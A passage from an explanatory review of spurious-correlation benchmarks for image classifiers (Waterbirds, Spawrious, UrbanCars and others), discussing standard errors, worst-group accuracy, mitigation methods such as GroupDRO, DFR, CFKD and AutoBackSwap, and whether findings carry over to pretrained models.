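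A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, but at this accuracy it means that scores for different scene types typically vary by about 5 points around their average. That seems plausible, since Li's aeroplanes lost far more accuracy on some backgrounds than on others. More test images of the same three scene types hardly help, whereas more types do:

| Test set, 45% accuracy and ρ = 0.01 | Standard error |
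|---|---|
| 900 images, ignoring scene type | 1.7 points |
| 900 images, 3 scene types | 3.3 points |
| 9,000 images, 3 scene types | 2.9 points |
| 900 images, 30 scene types | 1.9 points |

In practice someone would have to estimate ρ, and three scene types are far too few for a reliable estimate. With only three averages, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors (roughly 14 points here) on either side, instead of the usual two.

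A claim about new backgrounds in general needs the correction, and so the larger error, but the smaller error is right for a claim about accuracy on water towers, waterfalls and zen gardens. When two methods are compared on the same test, the scenes affect the comparison only if they favour one method over the other, so it is worth checking whether the same method leads on all three.

Systematic shift has a similar problem, because COCO-on-Places uses a single assignment of scenes to classes. Scoring each of the 72 swapped pairings separately could show which are difficult, but each has only 12 or 13 images, so the standard error would be about 13 percentage points at accuracies near 29%.

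### Waterbirds and its smallest group

Small samples cause more trouble when a benchmark reports *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on whichever combination of class and confound the model handles worst. Waterbirds, the dataset that Ming and colleagues used to study unfamiliar objects, is a standard example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it in four steps:

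1. They took a collection of bird photographs and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds.
2. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from Places. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests.
3. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on its usual scenery and the other 5% on the opposite kind.
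4. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each class on water and half on land.

The training set has 4,795 images. Only 56 of them show waterbirds on land, a recombination of bird and background that contradicts the rule that the background predicts the type of bird. The test set has 642 images of this kind.

With standard settings, an ERM network pretrained on ImageNet classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% when Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups as in training, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had apparently memorised many of the 56 images without learning a rule that worked for other waterbirds on land.

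The form of GroupDRO they introduced also generalised less well from small groups. Even with a strong penalty on large weights, its accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest. They added a term proportional to 1/√n to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size in training, so that small groups counted for more. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

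ERM's settings also mattered a great deal. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after a single epoch and 21.3% with the strong penalty, although its average accuracy stayed above 93%. For their final comparison, they searched over penalty strengths and stopping times for every method, choosing by worst-group accuracy on the validation set:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
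| ERM | 63.7% | 1.9 points |
| Reweighting to equalise the groups | 88.0% | 1.3 points |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 1.1 points |

The gap between ERM and the other methods is far too large to be due to the choice of test images. The gap between GroupDRO and reweighting is less certain, at 3.4 points, or two standard errors in an unpaired comparison. These standard errors also leave out variation from the randomness of training and the choice of the 56 exceptions. Training on a different 56 waterbirds on land might have raised or lowered the networks' accuracy on the rest.

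Sagawa and colleagues note that developers would not normally have such a balanced validation set. They balanced it to compare methods with stable settings, and expected a skewed set to make tuning noisier. The validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set, so if it had the same proportions, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. If accuracy on that group were near 64%, its standard error would be about 13 percentage points.

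### The worst of several noisy scores

Reporting the lowest of several scores introduces a downward bias. Suppose a classifier is equally good at nine classes, with a true accuracy of 36% on each, and the test has 100 images per class. Each class's score then has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the lowest of the nine will be about 29% on average. A reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier has a weak class.

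The bias is small when one group is much harder than the others, as waterbirds on land are for ERM, because chance rarely changes which group has the lowest accuracy. It is largest when the groups are about equally difficult. Methods such as GroupDRO are designed to bring the groups closer together, so when they succeed, the bias lowers their measured worst-group accuracy more. On Waterbirds, it lowers GroupDRO's result by at most a percentage point, because even the smaller test groups have 642 images. With a few dozen images per group, the bias could hide a real improvement.

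One remedy is to choose the worst group on the validation set and report its accuracy on the test set. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen group, although that group may not be the true worst if the validation set is noisy. Publishing every group's accuracy and number of images lets readers judge for themselves.

### With eight exceptions in training and two in validation

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested what happens when images that break the confound are scarce in both training and validation. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a confound strength of up to 98%. Each rare combination of class and confound had eight training images and two validation images. The test sets were mostly much larger.

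They trained ResNet-18 networks with ERM and then tried to correct them with five methods, including GroupDRO and these three:

- *DFR* retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- *RR-ClArC* finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the confound, then penalises the network for responding to it.
- *CFKD* (counterfactual knowledge distillation) creates new exceptions by altering existing images.

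The table gives the average, in per cent, of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and confound. The methods used true group labels, except for CFKD, which doesn't need them.

| Task and confound | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
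| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue; hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle; its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The follicle dataset is larger and less strongly confounded, with at least 93 training images in each group. DFR gained about 10 points on it but almost nothing on two of the other tasks. Delzer and Bender think the extra images are a likely reason for the difference, but they also note that the networks had already memorised most of the small sets that DFR retrained on, which left DFR little to correct.

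The validation sets were too small to choose settings reliably. Each rare group had only two images, so getting one more right raises the four-group average by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for one more image in a common group. A classifier that gets half of all exceptions right will get all four validation exceptions right one time in 16. If someone tried 50 such classifiers, with independent results, there would be a 96% chance that at least one got all four right.

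Delzer and Bender saw signs of this in their results. One method, P-ClArC, removes the confound's direction from the features at a chosen layer. On one version of the hair-colour task, validation accuracy was highest with layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with layer 6. On the follicles, the selected version scored 76.6% in the test, while another that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. Large searches made a lucky choice more likely, and Delzer and Bender suggest that GroupDRO gave steadier results partly because it had fewer settings to tune.

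The follicle test set was small. GroupDRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD all had the same worst-group accuracy, 66.7%, as one would expect with groups of about two dozen images. The standard error for a group of that size is nearly 10 percentage points.

### Creating the missing images

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets, counting the different versions of each task separately. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe how it works:

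1. An image generator alters a picture as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. A teacher, who can be a person or another network, checks whether the face is now smiling.
3. If only the watermark has changed, the altered picture keeps its original label and joins the training set as a new exception.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

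The teacher's answers also provide a way to choose settings without shifted validation images. Bender and colleagues measure how often the teacher agrees that an altered validation picture belongs to the new class. A classifier that relies on the watermark will produce many pictures that fail this check.

On the square and smiling tasks, with confound strength fixed, CFKD already did well with 1,000 training images and improved with more. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few images, then improved faster as the dataset grew but stayed below CFKD. With 1,000 images, CFKD was also much less sensitive to confound strength and still worked when the confound had no exceptions.

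In most of these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the confound. CFKD therefore used information that a developer with only biased images would lack, unless a person did the checking. This information mattered, because the classifier did no better than chance when the teacher answered at random.

The 2026 study isn't independent confirmation either, because both of its authors also worked on the 2025 paper and CFKD's scores on all five tasks in the table above are identical in the two papers. DFR's scores differ by 4 to 9 points on four of the five tasks, even though the sample sizes and confound strengths match. Differences in how the authors ran DFR may explain this, but the mismatch is another reason not to read much into small gaps with so few exceptions.

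Training can also allow for a small sample. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) use unlabelled pictures from new conditions to train a classifier for those conditions. When these pictures are scarce, they may represent the conditions badly, so the method trains the classifier for the worst case among distributions close to the observed one. The paper reports large improvements over existing methods on benchmarks including Waterbirds.

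### Planning a more precise test

The number of test images should depend on the smallest accuracy gap that would matter. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. It assumes accuracy near 36%. For the paired comparison, it also assumes that exactly one of the two methods is right on 15% of images.

| Gap between methods | Separate images for each method | Same images for both |
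|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,400 per method | 470 |
| 2 points | 9,000 per method | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 36,000 per method | 12,000 |

A validation group needs about 100 images to measure an accuracy near 50% to within 10 points, and about 400 to measure it to within 5. For worst-group accuracy, these numbers apply to the smallest group rather than the whole test set. The numbers don't allow for clustering by background, so the images should cover as many scene types as possible. Thirty scene types with 30 images each are much better than three with 300 each.

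Researchers who generate their own datasets can vary the data between runs as well as the starting weights. They can build five versions of a dataset and train one network on each, which takes about as much compute as training five networks on one version. Each version should have a new assignment of backgrounds to classes, new exceptions and a new selection of test scenes. Xu and Jaakkola did part of this by drawing new biasing scenes for each run. With five versions, the spread of the results reflects these choices as well as the randomness of training, and comparisons between methods stay paired if every method uses the same five versions.

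Five versions of the dataset give only a rough estimate of the spread, so ten or more would be better. If making more is impractical, resampling the existing test results is a partial substitute. The researcher draws scene types at random with replacement, then images within each type, and recalculates the gap between methods many times. This works poorly with three scene types, and it doesn't measure how the gap would vary with different training images. Each new version also needs its own validation set and its own search for settings, because a lucky choice of penalty on one version may not be repeated on the next.

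## Whether the findings carry over to realistic images and pretrained models

Ahmed and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on pictures no more than 64 pixels wide. Developers now usually start from a network already trained on millions or even billions of images. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) calls the older Colored MNIST "over-simplistic" and says it lacks the complex backgrounds of real photographs. Small images may also exaggerate the problem, if networks rely on the background because they can hardly recognise a tiny zebra.

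The usual defence of small benchmarks is that realistic images make causes harder to identify. In Beery and colleagues' camera-trap study, much more than the scenery changed between locations, whereas on COCO-on-Colours only the pairing of object and colour changed. Small benchmarks can therefore show that ordinary training produces the failure and which kinds of exception prevent it, but not how large the failure will be in another network or which remedy will work best there.

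### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) checked whether methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. It used published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. DFR, the last-layer retraining method, was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

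Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: an ordinary network should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

They measure the first two with standard deviations, across groups and across methods. For the third, they need a way to tell which benchmarks are similar, and they use a Bayes factor, also written K (here it has nothing to do with the number of classes):

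K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X stands for the test images in the worst group, Y for their correct labels, and P for the probability that a network assigns to those labels. M_ERM is a network trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same network trained with more weight on images from small groups. If the reweighted network gives the correct label for a waterbird on land a probability of 0.6 and the ERM network gives it 0.2, the natural log of the ratio is about 1.1. A value near zero means that reweighting makes little difference.

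The convergent validity score measures how steeply agreement between benchmarks falls as their values of K move apart. Higher is better in all three columns on the right:

| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
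| ImageNetBG (based on ImageNet-9) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its difficulty probably doesn't come from a confound. That would explain why its results disagree with those from Waterbirds. K also changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the data, rising with confound strength and falling when they added noise to the backgrounds of a confounded dataset.

A low K can also mean that reweighting doesn't work. On COCO-on-Places, ERM clearly depended on the background, but reweighting did no better than ERM in Shrestha and colleagues' rerun, so K would probably be close to zero despite the strong confound.

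The best method also varies more than the headline result suggests. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, LISA rather than DFR did best on Waterbirds, and it led reweighting by only 0.3 points. On Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, reweighting led LISA by 2 points.

They recommend that developers calculate K for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In a trial on eight datasets, they report that this gave the best result on five, including one tie. On MetaShift, the chosen method scored 7.7 points lower than ReSample, the method with the best average over the benchmarks they considered valid. Using ReSample on all eight datasets would have averaged 72.3%, slightly above the 71.8% from matching by K. The trial therefore supports filtering out poor benchmarks more than it supports matching by K.

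On many popular domain generalization benchmarks, ERM often has the highest accuracy, and methods that improve in-distribution accuracy usually improve accuracy on the shifted images too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this happens because the shifts in those benchmarks don't make the confounds harmful. Ahmed and colleagues' three tests avoid this problem, since ERM fails badly on all of them under systematic shift.

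### ImageNet-9 and a network trained on more classes

The ImageNet-9 test sets of Xiao and colleagues are a step towards realism because they recombine objects and backgrounds from real photographs, with 450 test images for each of the nine classes. Mixed-Rand tests random reassignment, and Mixed-Next tests systematic shift. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from the object's own class, which controls for the effects of pasting. None of these sets tests non-systematic shift.

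Xiao and colleagues tested the same type of network, a ResNet-50, after training it on either all of ImageNet or only the images from the nine classes:

| Training images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

The gap is much smaller after training on all of ImageNet, almost entirely because accuracy on Mixed-Same is lower. The network benefits less from a suitable background, and so depends less on the background by this measure. But its accuracy on Mixed-Rand is only slightly higher, so the smaller gap does not by itself show that broader training makes a network more robust.

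Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain the smaller gap. Training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, and changing the amount of training data by a factor of 16 had no noticeable effect. The more accurate networks they tested were generally better at predicting the class from the background alone, but also less affected by a wrong background.

*Inference Dynamics* makes the comparison stricter by pairing Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that show the same cut-out object in the same position, so only the background differs within each pair.

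### Spawrious and many-to-many confounds

Lynch and colleagues avoid pasting by generating whole pictures. Their dataset, Spawrious, has 152,064 images of four dog breeds in six settings: desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using prompts that varied the dog's fur and pose, the location and the time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

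In the *one-to-one* version, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in another. The remaining images have a background that all four breeds share. This resembles Ahmed and colleagues' design, which gives the minority group extra colours. At test time, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training, which is systematic shift. The exception is the medium level's corgis, which appear in snow, a background absent from that training set. The medium level's average therefore mixes systematic and non-systematic shift.

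In the *many-to-many* version, two breeds share two backgrounds. This is the arrangement that Lynch and colleagues call easy:

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | dirt | jungle | snow or beach |
| Dachshund | jungle | dirt | snow or beach |
| Labrador | snow | beach | dirt or jungle |
| Corgi | beach | snow | dirt or jungle |

The background narrows the answer to two breeds, but once the environments are combined it doesn't determine which of the two is correct. The network therefore has to learn how a bulldog differs from a dachshund, but not how it differs from a labrador, because the background always separates bulldogs from labradors. It can then mistake a bulldog in snow for a labrador or a corgi, even though it has learned a good deal about bulldogs.

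A method that compares environments can fail when a background is linked to a pair of breeds. Dirt appears with bulldogs in one environment and dachshunds in the other, so the method can detect that dirt is an unreliable sign of either breed. But dirt never appears with labradors or corgis in either environment, so its link to the bulldog–dachshund pair looks completely stable. A method that gives more weight to exceptions has no exceptions to use here. In the one-to-one version, it can emphasise the images with the shared background, where only the dog identifies the breed.

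The two versions therefore differ in more than the number of classes per background. A one-to-one confound at 100% strength would also leave no exceptions, and testing that case separately would be useful. Many-to-many confounds are not always harder. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 71% to 77% on the three one-to-one levels and 84%, 53% and 59% on the three many-to-many levels. They based the difficulty levels partly on ERM's results and give no theoretical reason for the order.

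The errors fit the background explanation. On the hardest one-to-one test, dachshunds appeared in snow, the usual background for labradors, and the most common error was classifying a dachshund as a labrador.

### Automatically swapping backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, offer a remedy that doesn't need exceptions in the training data. Their method, AutoBackSwap, creates them in three steps:

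1. A small network learns to find the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked which squares of a 16×16 grid contained the bird in 287 images, which took a little over four hours.
2. An existing image model fills the hole that the object leaves in the background.
3. During training, the program pastes each object onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class, after rotating, resizing and moving the object.

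The method randomly reassigns backgrounds in the training set, much like training on Mixed-Rand. Roder and Schweighofer tested it on Waterbirds with and without the usual exceptions. All the networks in the table are pretrained ResNet-50s, and the scores are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
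| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Pretraining did not prevent the failure. When every waterbird in the fine-tuning set was on water and every landbird on land, ERM classified only a third of the worst group correctly. GroupDRO and DFR did even worse, as expected of methods that depend on exceptions to this pattern. The comparison is also fairly strict about validation, because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training.

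They also tested worst-group accuracy on Spawrious. Each cell gives the easy, medium and hard levels in order:

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1 / 34.5 / 71.7 | 81.1 / 50.7 / 51.3 |
| GroupDRO | 91.9 / 54.9 / 80.1 | 77.6 / 47.3 / 47.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 / 72.5 / 81.4 | 92.6 / 78.0 / 64.3 |
| CLIP, no extra training | 79.6 / 90.3 / 79.6 | 92.4 / 87.2 / 79.9 |

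GroupDRO beat ERM at every one-to-one level and lost to it at every many-to-many level. The losses are only 3 to 4 points, about as large as the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude only that its advantage disappeared. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-50, GroupDRO still beat ERM on two of the three many-to-many levels. The levels are not directly comparable between the two studies, because the published description and the code assign different pairings to them, and Roder and Schweighofer followed the code.

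Training details also affect accuracy. On the easy one-to-one test, an ERM-trained ResNet-50 averaged 77.5% in Lynch and colleagues' study and 93.3% in the later one. This difference is larger than most differences between methods.

AutoBackSwap requires someone to know that the background is the confound, and Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that it doesn't address misleading features within the object. It also depends on removing the whole object from its old background. When the training labels marked only squares completely filled by the bird, accuracy fell sharply, probably because parts of birds remained in the supposedly empty backgrounds. The quality of the filling mattered much less, as using each picture's average colour instead of realistic scenery lowered accuracy by only a couple of points.

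CLIP did well on Spawrious without any training on it, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5%. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's pretraining data and that the Spawrious breeds have no strong links to particular backgrounds there. The wording may also explain some of the difference, because CLIP had to choose between the class names and "landbird" is an unusual word. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 60% with two classes, so the labels may have caused errors in addition to those caused by the backgrounds.

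### An audit of 194 pretrained models

One comparison of CLIP with a ResNet can't show whether larger models or better data reduce the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that link images with text. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and were collectively trained on 24 datasets. All were used *zero-shot*, meaning they chose the text description that best fit each image without any training on the task.

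The audit used ImageNet to measure general accuracy and two benchmarks, CelebA's hair-colour task and UrbanCars, to test for confounds. UrbanCars labels each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each car appears on an urban or country background beside an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The test includes all eight combinations of car type, background and object.

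The table shows rank correlations between model size and score. A value of 1 means larger models always scored higher, and 0 means no relationship.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Bigger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 and lower in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points. Moving up a size lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 34.4% in one model family and raised it from 52.8% to 79.2% in another. These results give no reason to expect a larger model to be more robust, but they vary too much to show that size reduces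 robustness.

Some of the swings may have little to do with backgrounds. With only two labels, a model with a slight bias towards "country" will do badly on urban cars in every setting, which lowers its worst-group accuracy. The wording of the descriptions can produce such a bias. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 different sentence templates, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19, although the overall pattern stayed the same.

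When only the background conflicted with the type of car, accuracy rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.25 when only the nearby object conflicted and 0.16 when both did. The weak relationship between size and robustness therefore seems to come mainly from the nearby objects.

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than scale. Models trained on the carefully filtered DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the averages cover different kinds of model. Other comparisons in the audit are less favourable to filtering. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and models trained on its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, both averaged 62.0%, and models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B,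 also filtered, averaged only 49.7%. On CelebA, though, DataComp-1B led CommonPool-1B by 28 points. The evidence for more data is more consistent than the evidence for filtering, at least on UrbanCars.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

The audit doesn't fit neatly into either definition of shift, because the experimenters did not choose the training images. Non-systematic shift is easy to confirm for COCO-on-Places, since the training set has only 13 types of scene. But nobody can confirm it for a model trained on billions of web images, which almost certainly include waterfalls and zen gardens. Some of these web datasets, including the one used to train OpenAI's original CLIP models, are also private.

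For a pretrained network, "unseen" can still mean absent from the fine-tuning images. That test is useful to a developer, but the score has a different meaning, because a network that recognises a dog in a zen garden may have learned to ignore the background or may have seen many dogs in gardens during pretraining.

Systematic shift is easier to preserve because it depends on which backgrounds usually go with which classes. A tester can estimate this from a sample, without seeing every training image, as Li did by counting buildings in COCO's aeroplane photographs. A tester could do the same kind of count in a large public collection to find backgrounds that are common for one class and rare for another, then swap them and report both accuracy and the follow rate. The estimate would be less reliable for a model whose private training data differed from the public collection.

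The distance scale of Bersch and colleagues can grade object-background pairings without the training data, but it measures similarity between classes, not how often the object and background occur together. Accuracy fell with distance overall but rose for a minority of backgrounds, and these increases were more common for human environments than for natural scenes. A large distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a background will mislead a model.

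Yang, Lee and colleagues collected questions about real images that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had answered wrongly, then used people and models to select those that involved misleading features. This method finds failures in realistic conditions without any knowledge of the pretraining data. However, a test built from one model's mistakes may be unfairly hard for that model, and it can't show how common such failures are.

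An experimenter can make the pairing of class and confound exact in the fine-tuning set, as Roder and Schweighofer did by removing the exceptions from Waterbirds. Confound strength in that set is then 100%, but the pretraining data may have included ducks on land. A good score could come from that pretraining, so the test should also include a network trained from scratch for comparison.
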